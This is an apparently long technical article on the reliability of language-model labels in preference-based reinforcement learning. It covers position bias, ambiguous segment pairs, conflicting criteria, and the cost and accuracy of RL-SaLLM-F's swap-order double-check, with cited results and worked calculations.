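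On the full benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself least often of the thirteen models, on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones. The rates were 14% and 44% for GPT-5-Chat, and 16% and 50% for GPT-4o-mini, the model that labels segments in RL-SaLLM-F. Larger models were not always more consistent. Qwen3 4B contradicted itself less often (13% and 39%) than the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 (16% and 41%).

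SAGE also provides a minimum error rate without a reference set. For each question, the researchers counted the fewest changes that would make a model's 30 judgments about the six answers fit a ranking, with ties allowed. GPT-5-Chat's judgments needed 6.7 changes on average in the hard version, so at least 22% of them were wrong if the answers have a true ranking. Each pair with contradictory verdicts requires at least one change, and these pairs account for 6.5 of the 6.7. Circular preferences, in which a model puts A above B, B above C and C above A, added little. The calculation does not work for a task like the ring in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the correct preferences are circular.

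Among the thirteen models, those that contradicted themselves more often also disagreed with the reference labels more often. The rank correlation was 0.89 on one benchmark and 0.80 on another, so consistency is useful for choosing which models to test further.

Zhang and colleagues used pairs of news summaries to measure which position a model favours, which a contradiction rate does not show. Three models replied with a single letter at temperature 0, which removes most of the chance variation. The table covers only the pairs on which a model's verdict changed after the two summaries swapped positions.

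| Model | Changed verdicts | First position both times | Second position both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second summary. Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively unaffected by position because the range for its estimated bias includes zero. However, its raw counts favour the second position by 68 to 38, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 200 times.

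To estimate the size of the bias, their method assumes that position adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. If θ stands for the model's preference for summary A over summary B, and β for its preference for the first position, then

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \begin{cases} 2\theta + 2\beta & \text{if A comes first} \\ 2\theta - 2\beta & \text{if A comes second} \end{cases}$$

If each pair is shown in only one order, a preference for A can't be distinguished from a preference for A's position. With both orders, adding the two equations removes β, and subtracting them removes θ. The estimates of β were −0.11 for DeepSeek, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku. These estimates imply that, ignoring ties, the models would choose the second of two equally good summaries about 55%, 76% and 99% of the time, respectively.

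The position a model favors varies with the model and the task. Gao and colleagues tested seven models on translations from English to Chinese. When judging style, GPT-4o chose the translation in first position 70% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B chose the one in second position 64% of the time. On average, the models kept the same verdict after the order was swapped for 65.6% of pairs on faithfulness, 67.4% on fluency and 65.6% on style. The highest rate was DeepSeek-R1's 81% on fluency, and the lowest was GPT-4o's 51.5% on style.

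Testing accuracy in only one order can therefore be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the human majority on 61.4% of the style comparisons in the original order, but on only 49.8%, about the level of guessing, with the translations swapped.

### Whether close pairs make position bias worse

Several leading models contradicted themselves about three times as often in the hard version of SAGE, where the two answers are close in quality. Position may matter most in such comparisons, but chance variation also increases when a model is nearly undecided, and SAGE does not separate the two effects.

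In theory, position bias of the same strength should change more verdicts on close pairs than on clear ones. Under the formula above, if two summaries are equally good, GPT-4o-mini would choose a given one 24% of the time when it comes first and 76% when it comes second, a difference of 52 points. If one summary is so much better that the model would choose it 98% of the time without bias, the same bias would change this to 94% when it comes first and 99% when it comes second.

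Gao and colleagues did not find a consistent pattern. They called a pair easy if all three annotators agreed and hard if only two did. When judging fluency in English-to-Chinese translations, the seven models on average kept their verdict after a swap on 70% of easy pairs and 59% of hard ones. For Russian-to-Chinese translations, the figures were 68% and 74%. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a pair that all three annotators called a tie counts as easy even though the translations are equally good. The hard groups were also small. The published percentages for English to Chinese imply fewer than 60 hard pairs per criterion, so each model's result has a margin of error of roughly 11 to 16 percentage points.

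The evidence suggests that language models give contradictory answers more often on close pairs, but it does not show how much of the increase comes from the order in which the responses appear. Repeating each query in both orders, on easy and hard pairs, would measure that share.

### From text to trajectories

The rates for chatbot answers, summaries and translations cannot simply be applied to an agent's behaviour. A model judging prose has thousands of words of similar text to draw on, whereas one labelling a robot's behaviour may receive lists of coordinates or a few small images. The prompts also differ, since GPT-4o-mini gave only one letter when it compared summaries but writes an analysis first in RL-SaLLM-F. The formulas and tests still apply to trajectories because they depend only on the answers.

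GPT-4 preferred the second position in Nait El Barj and Sautory's maze experiment. If the better route came first as often as second, this preference corresponds to a difference of about 13 points between GPT-4's accuracy in the two orders. This effect is modest compared with GPT-4o-mini's on summaries, though the model, the prompt and the difficulty of the pairs all differed.

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on whole trajectories from chatbots rather than robots. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs of written records. Each record contains a user's requests, the agent's messages, its calls to outside tools such as search programs, and the results of those calls. In 484 pairs the agent has to plan a complex task, and in 361 it has to recover from an error. Another 275 concern tools that are irrelevant or unavailable, and 51 concern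 unsafe requests that the agent should refuse.

About 70% of the trajectories are unaltered attempts by various models. The rest contain deliberate faults, such as a forgotten budget limit or a failed call that the agent repeats unchanged. Three language models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired higher-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones. They kept a pair only if a separate direct comparison confirmed the winner. This filter removes many ambiguous pairs, so the benchmark should be easier in that respect than pairs drawn at random from a replay buffer.

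Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusals. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If each option wins half the time, the two people made the same choice on about 86% of the complex planning pairs and 93% of the refusal pairs. These figures don't measure how often people agreed with the language models' labels.

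The best judge, Qwen-Plus, had an average accuracy of 70.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Flash 69.1% and GPT-5 68.5%. The average weights seven categories equally, including one with only 51 pairs, so its margin of error is about 3 points and the order of these four models means little. Differences between categories were much larger. GPT-5 was right on 85% of the refusals but on only 46% of the hardest planning conversations, which is no better than guessing. The judges' accuracy was fairly stable for inputs of up to 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several scored below 50%.

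Wang and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. This prevents a position bias from raising or lowering a judge's score, but it also hides the bias. A judge that is right in both orders on 40% of pairs, and picks the same position both times on the other 60%, has an average accuracy of 70%. A judge that never contradicts itself but is wrong about 30% of pairs also has an average accuracy of 70%. Publishing the rate of contradictions alongside the accuracy would distinguish the two judges.

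Some of the errors came from misleading features of the trajectories. When no tool was needed, judges often preferred an agent that called tools anyway over one that answered directly. They also tended to favor an agent that tried again after an error, even if it repeated the same failed call. A judge with these biases can give the same wrong answer every time the comparison is repeated or the order is swapped, so only a reference set that includes such cases will reveal the problem.

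The newest judges in these four studies of text and tool use include GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None of the studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and none measures how often a model changes its verdict on a robot's movements when the segments swap places. A researcher who wants to use a current model on a control task therefore has to run the test. Testing 400 pairs with two queries in each order takes 1,600 queries. That is fewer than the 4,000 RL-SaLLM-F uses in a single training run to compare 2,000 pairs in both orders.

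## Comparisons that have no clear winner

An accurate labeller with a good prompt will still give unreliable labels if neither segment is clearly better. Tu and colleagues call this problem *query ambiguity*. They noticed it when language models compared segments from a poor policy, especially early in training. The language models struggled to tell which of two failed attempts was better, and the reward model then learned from their answers.

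People have the same difficulty. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) describes the "indistinguishability of segments" as an obstacle to preference learning in general. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "ambiguous queries" for pairs so similar that people cannot give a clear preference.

Two segments that look very different can also lack a clear winner, because each is better by a different reasonable criterion. In other cases, there is a clear winner, but the labeller cannot identify it because the query leaves out the necessary information.

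### Segments with nearly equal progress

A labeller's estimates of progress always contain some error. Suppose it compares two pictures of partly open drawers, and its estimate of how far each drawer is open has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The table shows how often it would correctly choose the drawer that is further open.

| True difference | Right choices |
|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 56% |
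| 0.5 cm | 64% |
| 1 cm | 76% |
| 2 cm | 92% |
| 4 cm | 99.8% |

The labeller is equally skilled in every row, so how ambiguous a pair is depends on the size of the difference compared with the labeller's error. A better model or a sharper image reduces the error and makes more pairs usable, but some pairs will always be too close.

Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in the labels from RL-VLM-F. They sorted image pairs into ten groups by the difference in task progress and counted the correct labels, wrong labels and refusals to choose in each group. As the difference grew, errors and refusals generally both became rarer. The trend was clearest for balancing a pole, opening a drawer and moving a football into a goal. On every task, the model gave more correct labels than wrong ones overall.

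The reference labels in this analysis came from each environment's reward, which does not always match task progress. In the sweeping task, the reward also favours grasping the cube, so a vision-language model that preferred the cube closer to the hole could be marked wrong even when the difference in progress was large. This may be one reason the trend was less clear on some tasks.

A model should decline to choose when two options are too close to rank, but some models name a winner anyway. Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Success is not Enough*, tested this with videos of household tasks, such as handing over scissors or taking a spoon out of a jar. Every video showed the task completed, but some showed it done badly, for example with sauce spilled. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, compared pairs with a clear winner, pairs of good videos and pairs of bad ones.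 Its prompt included worked examples of each kind.

| Pair | Right answer | GPT-4V was right |
|---|---|---|
| One good video, one bad | The good one | 95.6% |
| Two good videos | No preference | 3.7% |
| Two bad videos with the same fault | No preference | 0% |

The researchers made each pair of good videos by mirroring a single video left to right, so the two could not differ in quality. GPT-4V still called one perfect and the other flawed, and invented a fault to explain its choice. GPT-4V would have looked like an excellent labeller in a test with only good-bad pairs.

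These results date from January 2024, and newer models may do better, but some recent small models have the same problem. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, an open model called Ovis2 labelled every ordered pairing of 100 images for each task, including each image paired with itself. On the button and window tasks, it declared no ties in 10,000 answers for each task, so it must have named a winner all 100 times it compared an image with itself.

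Larger models may be less likely to pick a winner when a comparison is unclear. In Tu and colleagues' drawer-opening experiment, GPT-4o, which cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, labeled more comparisons as ties.

Each model labelled segments from its own training run, so the two models judged different pairs. The agent trained on GPT-4o's labels performed better, which would normally produce fewer ties. GPT-4o still declared more ties, probably because it was more cautious about picking a winner. Only a test on identical pairs could confirm this.

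### Criteria that conflict

More careful measurement does not help when two criteria favour different segments. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, compare three ways of judging a segment:

- **Summed reward** adds up the rewards the agent collected during the segment.
- **Regret** adds up how much each action cost the agent compared with the best action available at that moment.
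- **Change in expected return** also counts the agent's prospects. It adds the best return still available at the end of the segment to the summed reward, then subtracts the best return available at the start.

One of their examples is a vehicle on a grid that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose it starts ten moves from the goal, so its best possible return is 50 − 10 = 40. In one three-move segment it drives away from the goal and picks up a coin, and in the other it drives straight towards the goal.

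| | Away, with a coin | Towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −2 | −3 |
| Best return available at the end | 37 | 43 |
| Change in expected return | −2 + 37 − 40 = −5 | −3 + 43 − 40 = 0 |

The detour scores 1 point higher on summed reward, but the direct route scores 5 points higher on change in expected return. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller who correctly judged by summed reward would choose the detour 73% of the time, while one who correctly judged by change in expected return would choose it less than 1% of the time.

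In this example, regret agrees with change in expected return because every move has a predictable result. The two can differ when results are random. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit. One exit has a sheep on it, and a vehicle sent there loses 50 points. Regret favours the segment with the better decisions, whereas change in expected return favours the one that ended better.

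The criterion also determines whether a pair is a tie. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example of two segments that both lose 2 points. A scripted teacher that sums rewards would rate them equal, but regret favours one of them, and the paper suggests that most readers would probably prefer the same one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) introduced regret as an alternative to summed reward, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that it fits people's choices better.

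The usual method of training a reward model assumes that the labeller compared sums of reward. If the labeller instead judged whether the agent was getting closer to the goal, the model will learn incorrect rewards from some of the labels.

### The button-pressing pair

The logged query from Tu and colleagues' button task contains this kind of conflict. They cite it as an example of a pair that language models struggle to evaluate. The coordinates give the following distances between the robot's hand and the target (where the button should end up).

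| From the hand to the target | First segment | Second segment |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 0.337 → 0.370 | 0.486 → 0.467 |
| Horizontal distance | 0.049 → 0.086 | 0.370 → 0.376 |
| Height above the target | 0.334 → 0.360 | 0.315 → 0.277 |

The first hand is closer to the object but moving away from it, while the second is farther away but approaching. The first hand is better if the comparison is about position, and the second is better if it is about direction of movement.

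The second hand's approach is less promising than it looks, because the hand gets closer only by sinking and remains more than a third of a unit to one side of the target. The direction of the push also matters, because the button has to travel 0.094 along one horizontal axis and both hands are already beyond the end of that path. If the robot has to press the button from the front, both hands are on the wrong side. The first has moved 0.020 back towards the front and the second has moved 0.009 farther from it, which would favour the first segment.

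The prompt doesn't specify how to judge which segment does better at achieving the goal, so GPT-4o-mini had to choose a criterion. It used the direction of movement and chose the second segment, and it chose that same segment when the order was reversed.

The model preferred the same response in both orders, so the pair passed the double-check and its label went into the training data. This consistency does not show that the question had only one reasonable answer.

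Training on the label then pushes the reward model's total score up for ten states about 0.48 from the target and down for ten states about 0.35 from it. If the reward model learned that greater distance is good, the agent would learn to stay away from the button. The reward model could instead learn that movement towards the button is good, because each state includes the hand's previous position. The label fits both explanations, and only labels on other pairs can show which is right.

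### Information missing from the query

A pair can have a clear winner by every criterion and still be ambiguous to a labeller that cannot see the relevant difference. A photograph of a gripper beside a handle does not show whether the gripper is holding it. Two photographs from the same fixed camera may look identical even when an object is several centimetres farther from the camera in one of them. The scripted teacher reads the simulator's exact state and can find the winner, so its labels may be impossible to match from images alone.

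Sometimes the information is in the query but the model misses it. In Guan and colleagues' study, GPT-4V also reviewed videos one at a time. It correctly judged only 6% of the good videos to be free of faults. This rose to 98% after people told it which events in its criticism had not happened. However, the share of bad videos it recognised as faulty fell from 93% to 78%, because it often deleted a criticism instead of correcting it.

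In another test, the researchers replaced the video with a written account of what happened, and GPT-4 identified and explained the fault in 110 of 114 cases. GPT-4V, working from video frames, had caught 69% of the faults that people had listed. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a person who writes an account has already picked out the important events, but they suggest that the model could tell good behaviour from bad and had more trouble working out what the robot did.

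### Why the problem is worst early in training

An untrained agent fails at almost everything, so most pairs contain two failures. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini rate one segment at a time instead of comparing two. Early in training, Gemini rated most segments "bad".

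A calculation shows how much this can affect accuracy. Suppose every segment is either good or bad, and the labeller is right on 95% of pairs that contain one of each and guesses on the rest. If a share *g* of the segments is good, a random pair contains one of each with probability 2*g*(1 − *g*).

| Good segments | Pairs with one good and one bad | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 52% |
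| 10% | 18% | 58% |
| 30% | 42% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 18% | 58% |

The labeller's ability is the same in every row, but its accuracy rises as the agent starts to succeed, then falls when nearly all the segments are good. The fall may come late or not at all, because the replay buffer still contains early failures that the program can pair with recent successes.

Tu and colleagues measured label accuracy in a real training run. They replaced the scripted teacher in PEBBLE with GPT-4o-mini and trained an agent to press the button, without double-checking the labels or adding imagined segments. On average, only 58.2% of the labels agreed with the scripted teacher's. Label accuracy and the agent's performance both stayed low throughout the run.

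This result matches the second row of the table, but the model was not necessarily guessing on 82% of the pairs, because a labeller that was right on 58% of every kind of pair would have the same average. Some of the disagreements may also be near-ties rather than mistakes. Tu and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why their full system's accuracy remained limited.

When 42% of the labels are wrong, the reward model learns little from them and gives the agent a poor training signal, so the agent keeps failing and the next batch of pairs is just as hard to judge. The scripted teacher avoids this cycle because it can detect tiny differences between failures.

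Completely random labels on equal segments would do little harm if there were enough of them, because they would favour each segment equally often. But a training run has only a few thousand labels, so the reward model can fit chance patterns in them. It can also learn a systematic bias, such as a preference for the smoother of two useless movements.

The cycle can also help the agent. In another set of runs on the button task, Tu and colleagues added imagined segments written by GPT-4o-mini to the reward model's training data, again without the double-check. The labeller and the prompt for comparing real segments stayed the same, but label accuracy on those segments was 63.1%, probably because a better agent produced pairs that were easier to judge.

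### Finding the cause

The three causes need different remedies, so a researcher should find out which one is responsible before paying for more queries. A sample of about 50 pairs that the labeller got wrong or answered inconsistently is enough to look for a common cause.

Missing information is the easiest to test for. Repeating the same query cannot supply what it left out, so the researcher can add the information, such as an earlier frame, a second camera angle or the width of the gripper's opening, and ask again. If the answers become accurate, later queries need that information too. If they don't, the researcher can check the model's written description of each segment. A false description means the model misread the input, and a program that measures the relevant quantity may help more than another image.

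The researcher can detect conflicting criteria by asking about each one separately. For the button pair, this means asking which hand ends closer to the target and which hand moved towards it. If the model consistently picks one segment for the first question and the other for the second, the criteria conflict. Somebody then has to decide which criterion matters more, because using a stronger model would not reveal what the task's designer wants. For example, the reference labels in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* are based on the object's distance from its goal, and the gripper's distance from the object is used only to break ties.

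Experiments with people suggest that the wording of the question can help them judge by a chosen criterion, but not reliably. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to make people do this. Showing them the calculated values, or training them to use the criterion, brought their choices close to it. Changing only the question had a significant effect for some criteria and settings but not others. In a follow-up experiment, people trained on one task had to apply their criterion to a new one. For one criterion, their choices in the new task did not follow it, possibly because the process was too tiring. A language model can receive the full criterion with every query, but the researcher still has to check that the model follows it.

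If the query is complete and the criterion is clear but the answers still vary, the segments are probably too similar for that labeller to tell apart. Comparing a segment with itself is a useful control, because a model that picks a winner there will also pick winners without good reason in other comparisons. When two segments are too similar, the remedy is to accept a tie, discard the pair or choose segments that differ more. Very easy pairs are also less useful, because the reward model may already rank them correctly and would learn little from another label. *S-EPOA* therefore tries to select pairs that are both informative and possible to tell apart.

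*CLARIFY* learns which pairs to avoid. It trains a network to place segments close together if a labeller could not choose between them and far apart if the labeller could. It then favours pairs at distances where clear answers have been common. Mu and colleagues tested it on fixed collections of recorded behaviour, with scripted teachers that skipped some comparisons. In drawer opening, its agents succeeded 84% of the time at a skip-rate setting of 0.5, compared with 73% for the best of the five other preference-learning methods. At 0.7, its agents succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the best other method. Using this approach with a language model requires one that indicates when it cannot choose. Ovis2 never declared a tie on the button task, so it would give the network no examples of pairs to avoid.

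## Double-checking a label by swapping the order

A model that never labels two segments as a tie may still give contradictory answers when their order is swapped. RL-SaLLM-F uses these contradictions to filter its labels, which Tu and colleagues call the double-check. Such contradictions remain common. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of judgments about advertising in chatbot answers, eight language models gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31.4% of the time on average.

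### The procedure

1. The program draws two segments, A and B, from the replay buffer and writes them out as coordinates.
2. It asks GPT-4o-mini which segment does better, with A first and B second.
3. It sends the same prompt again with B first and A second.
4. It translates both answers from positions into segments. "First" means A in the first query and B in the second.
5. If both answers name the same segment, it stores the pair with that label. Otherwise it discards the pair.

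| Answer with A first | Answer with B first | Segments named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | A, A | Stored as "A is better" |
| Second | First | B, B | Stored as "B is better" |
| First | First | A, B | Discarded |
| Second | Second | B, A | Discarded |
| First or second | No difference | One segment, then neither | Discarded |
| No difference | First or second | Neither, then one segment | Discarded |
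| No difference | No difference | Neither | Discarded |

In the last row, both answers are ties, so the pair is also discarded. The discard rate therefore includes consistent ties as well as contradictions.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. A program that compares the raw answers will keep the pairs where the model chose the same position twice and throw away the consistent ones.

### Why the second query swaps the order

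Sending the identical prompt twice would take as many queries and would also catch some random mistakes, but it would not catch a preference for the segment in a particular position. The table compares repeating the prompt with swapping the order for four imaginary labellers, with the better segment first in half of the pairs.

| Labeller | Accuracy of one answer | Same order twice | Swapped order |
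|---|---|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time in either order | 75% | Keeps 63%, of which 90% right | Keeps 63%, of which 90% right |
| Right 60% of the time when the better segment is first, 90% when it is second | 75% | Keeps 67%, of which 87% right | Keeps 58%, of which 93% right |
| Always picks the second position | 50% | Keeps 100%, of which 50% right | Keeps nothing |
| Always right on 75% of pairs, always wrong on the others | 75% | Keeps 100%, of which 75% right | Keeps 100%, of which 75% right |

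The swap removes all of the third labeller's labels, as it should, because none of them depends on the segments. It removes more of the second labeller's pairs than a plain repeat does, and the remaining labels are more accurate.

The formula for position bias that Zhang and colleagues used on news summaries shows why. As before, θ stands for the model's preference for A and β for its preference for the first position. If the two answers are independent, the odds that a kept label names A are

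$$\frac{P(\text{both answers name A})}{P(\text{both answers name B})} = e^{2\theta+2\beta}\cdot e^{2\theta-2\beta} = e^{4\theta}$$

The bias cancels. It affects how many pairs survive, but not how accurate the surviving labels are.

A strong position bias can make the check better at catching ties. If two segments are equally good, a labeller without position bias answers at random and agrees with itself half the time, so half of these pairs pass the check with meaningless labels. A labeller as biased as Claude Haiku 4.5 was on the summaries would name the second position almost every time, so its two answers would usually conflict and only about 2% of these pairs would pass.

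The fourth labeller in the table is the only one the check cannot help. If the model misreads a segment or judges by a questionable criterion, it can do so in both orders, as GPT-4o-mini did with the button-pressing pair.

In *HRLAIF*, a study of chatbot training, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT score two answers to the same question in both orders and chose the answer with the higher average score. People then checked 500 pairs from each main category. Excluding ties, the labels were right on 78% of pairs for open questions, 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers even when they were wrong, and swapping the order doesn't correct this. Li and colleagues then had ChatGPT check each final answer against a known solution before judging the reasoning, and accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics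 and 82% for multiple-choice questions.

### The gain when errors are independent

Suppose the labeller always names a winner and is right with probability p in either order, and that a mistake in one answer makes a mistake in the other no more likely. Both answers are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². In every other case they contradict each other. This gives

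$$\text{kept share} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

$$\text{accuracy of kept labels} = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

| Accuracy of one answer | Pairs kept | Accuracy of kept labels |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 31% |
| 55% | 51% | 60% |
| 63% | 53% | 74% |
| 70% | 58% | 84% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% |

The check squares the odds that a label is right. At 63% accuracy, the odds are 63 to 37, or 1.7 to 1, and squaring them gives 2.9 to 1, or 74% accuracy. If a labeller is wrong more often than right, the check lowers its accuracy, as the first row shows, because its two answers agree more often on the wrong label than on the right one.

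Double-checking takes the most queries per stored label when labels are poor. At 63% accuracy, the program makes two queries per pair and discards 47% of the pairs, so it needs almost four queries for each label it stores.

### What the check did in RL-SaLLM-F

Tu and colleagues ran the full system and a version without the double-check on four tasks. Both versions added imagined segments to the training data. The table gives averages over five runs and the values the formulas predict if p is the accuracy measured without the check.

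| | Button press | Door open | Door unlock | Handle pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy without the check | 63.06% | 60.07% | 66.29% | 61.13% |
| Label accuracy with the check | 72.30% | 65.21% | 71.66% | 67.73% |
| Predicted accuracy with the check | 74.5% | 69.4% | 79.5% | 71.2% |
| Pairs discarded | 36.70% | 37.89% | 34.14% | 37.42% |
| Predicted discards | 46.6% | 48.0% | 44.7% | 47.5% |

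On every task, accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher with the check but still lower than predicted. The share of pairs the program discarded was also about ten points lower than predicted. Both gaps suggest that when GPT-4o-mini's first answer was wrong, its second was more likely than usual to be wrong too.

However, the two versions trained different agents, so GPT-4o-mini judged different pairs in each. In another experiment, Tu and colleagues trained agents on imagined segments alone, while GPT-4o-mini still labelled each real pair once for the record. The labelling was the same as in the version without the check, and only the agents differed. Label accuracy barely changed on the button task, at 62.77%, but on the door-unlocking task it was 59.64% instead of 66.29%. A change of agent can therefore shift label accuracy by as much as the double-check appears to. Scoring the first answer and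 the double-checked answer on the same pairs would have separated the two effects.

The check also helped when Tu and colleagues left out the imagined segments. It raised accuracy on the button task from 58.2% to 64.8%, close to the 66% that the formula predicts. The agent did better too, but it learned slowly and never mastered the task.

The learning curves suggest that the double-check matters less than the system's other addition, the imagined segments. Removing either one lowered success rates on the four tasks, but removing the imagined segments lowered them much more. When imagined segments were used, the double-check mainly made training steadier. Double-checking also did not guarantee a sensible reward. In one test recording, the arm presses the button and then slides off it, so the button springs back. A reward model trained on double-checked labels without imagined segments gave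 this attempt a high reward from step 130 to step 145. Tu and colleagues suspect that such anomalies come from labelling errors or badly imagined segments, and only labelling errors could apply to this model.

The double-check raises the cost of a training run from about $1.75 to $2.19. It doubles the number of comparisons, but the total rises by only a quarter because it also includes the cost of writing the imagined segments, which stays the same. At these prices, losing the 37% of pairs that the program discards matters more than spending the extra 44 cents.

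### Wrong labels that passed

The 72.3% probably covers only the pairs that were kept. Tu and colleagues write that they extracted "all sampled trajectory pairs", which might include the discarded ones, but a discarded pair has no label to compare with the scripted teacher's.

Their other numbers support this reading. If the accuracy covers only kept pairs, we can work backwards to the accuracy of a single answer. When two answers contradict each other, exactly one agrees with the scripted teacher, so half of the answers about discarded pairs are right, ignoring pairs on which the model declared a tie.

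| Share of all pairs | Button press | Door open | Door unlock | Handle pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, label right | 45.8% | 40.5% | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| Kept, label wrong | 17.5% | 21.6% | 18.7% | 20.2% |
| Discarded | 36.7% | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.4% |
| **Implied accuracy of one answer** | 64.1% | 59.4% | 64.3% | 61.1% |

On all four tasks, the last row is within about two points of the accuracy that Tu and colleagues measured without the check. This suggests that the figures don't cover all pairs, since the match would then be a coincidence. It also suggests that filtering, rather than a better agent, accounts for most of the difference between the two versions.

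On the button task, then, about 17.5% of all pairs received a wrong label that passed the check. With independent errors and a single-answer accuracy of 64.1%, the figure would have been 13%. A correlation ρ between the errors in the two answers changes the rate of contradictions to

$$2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

When p = 0.641 and the discard rate is 36.7%, ρ is about 0.2. On the other three tasks, ρ is between 0.21 and 0.26.

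This correlation could mean that GPT-4o-mini repeated its misreadings, but it could also mean that some pairs were harder than others. A labeller that knew the right answer on 28% of pairs and guessed at random on the other 72% would, by chance, give the same answer in both orders on half of the pairs it guessed. It would keep 64% of all pairs and label 72% of those correctly, so 18% of all pairs would be kept with a wrong label. These figures almost exactly match those from the button task, even though this labeller never repeats a misreading.

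More queries about the same pairs would show whether the model was guessing at random or misreading them. If it guessed wrong twice, it would still have an even chance of being right the third time, whereas a misreading would usually recur.

### One checked pair or two fresh ones

The second query could instead have been used to label a new pair. The 4,000 queries in a training run would then label 4,000 pairs once each.

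One way to compare these options is to measure the useful signal in each set of labels. Among N labels with accuracy p, the right ones outnumber the wrong ones by N(2p − 1) on average. N coin flips would typically produce a lead of around √N by chance. Dividing the first lead by the second and squaring the result gives N(2p − 1)², so each label contributes a signal of (2p − 1)². This signal rises from 0 at 50% accuracy to 1 at 100%.

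For the button task, with an accuracy of 64.1% for single answers, the comparison is as follows.

| | 2,000 pairs, each checked | 4,000 pairs, each asked once |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Labels stored | 1,266 | 4,000 |
| Right labels | 915 | 2,565 |
| Wrong labels | 351 | 1,435 |
| Signal per query | 0.063 | 0.080 |

Labeling fresh pairs gives about a quarter more signal per query here than double-checking. If errors are independent, fresh pairs always give at least as much. The signal from a checked pair is (2p − 1)² divided by the kept share, and it takes two queries. Since the kept share is at least one half, the signal per query is at most (2p − 1)², which is the signal from a fresh pair.

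The result can reverse when position causes most of the errors. Suppose a labeller picks the correct option in either order for 40% of pairs, and always picks the second option for the rest. Its single answers are right 70% of the time, which gives a signal of 0.16 per query. The double-check keeps only the 40%, all correctly labelled, which gives a signal of 0.20 per query. A researcher can tell which situation applies by running the repeat and swap tests on a reference set.

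The calculation assumes that new pairs are plentiful and take no effort to obtain, that each appears in a random order, and that a label is equally useful whichever pair it belongs to. It also assumes that training averages out the wrong labels. A neural network trained on a few thousand labels may memorise some of the wrong ones instead, which favours the smaller, cleaner set. In RL-SaLLM-F, a wrong label also gives GPT-4o-mini a worse starting point, because the model writes the imagined segment as an improvement on whichever segment was labelled better.

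Research on other kinds of labelling supports both labelling more examples once and rechecking old labels. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) proves that, on a fixed budget, it is better to label many examples once when the quality of the labellers exceeds a threshold. In *ActiveLab* (2023), a method for choosing which examples to label next, relabelling old examples appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong, even with a huge supply of unlabelled examples. GPT-4o-mini's error rate is well above 20%. But ActiveLab relabels an example only where another label is predicted to help, while RL-SaLLM-F double-checks every pair. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) finds that rechecking labels at random reduces errors, but that selecting suspicious labels works better.

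An experiment with equal numbers of queries would show whether agents learn better from double-checked labels or from more pairs labelled once. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) uses a suitable design, comparing models trained on 12,000 examples labelled once with models trained on 4,000 examples labelled three times, so that each set takes 12,000 annotations. Tu and colleagues reported no such comparison. Their version without the double-check also labelled 2,000 pairs but used half as many queries, so the full system's advantage over it includes the benefit of the extra queries.

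### Discarding, declaring a tie or averaging

RL-SaLLM-F throws contradictory pairs away. Two other treatments keep them in the training data.

One way to handle contradictory answers is to record a tie, with y = 0.5. The loss is then lowest when the reward model gives both segments the same total reward. This is reasonable if the language model gave contradictory answers because the segments are equally good. If position bias caused the contradiction, the segments may differ greatly in quality, and the tie trains the reward model to ignore that difference.

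Tu and colleagues tried keeping contradictory pairs as ties and found that discarding them worked better. Early in training, GPT-4o-mini could not tell the segments apart and hallucinated differences between them, and keeping those pairs as ties harmed the reward model. Luu and colleagues also got slightly better results without ties, although their ties were pairs the model had labeled as equal, not pairs with contradictory answers.

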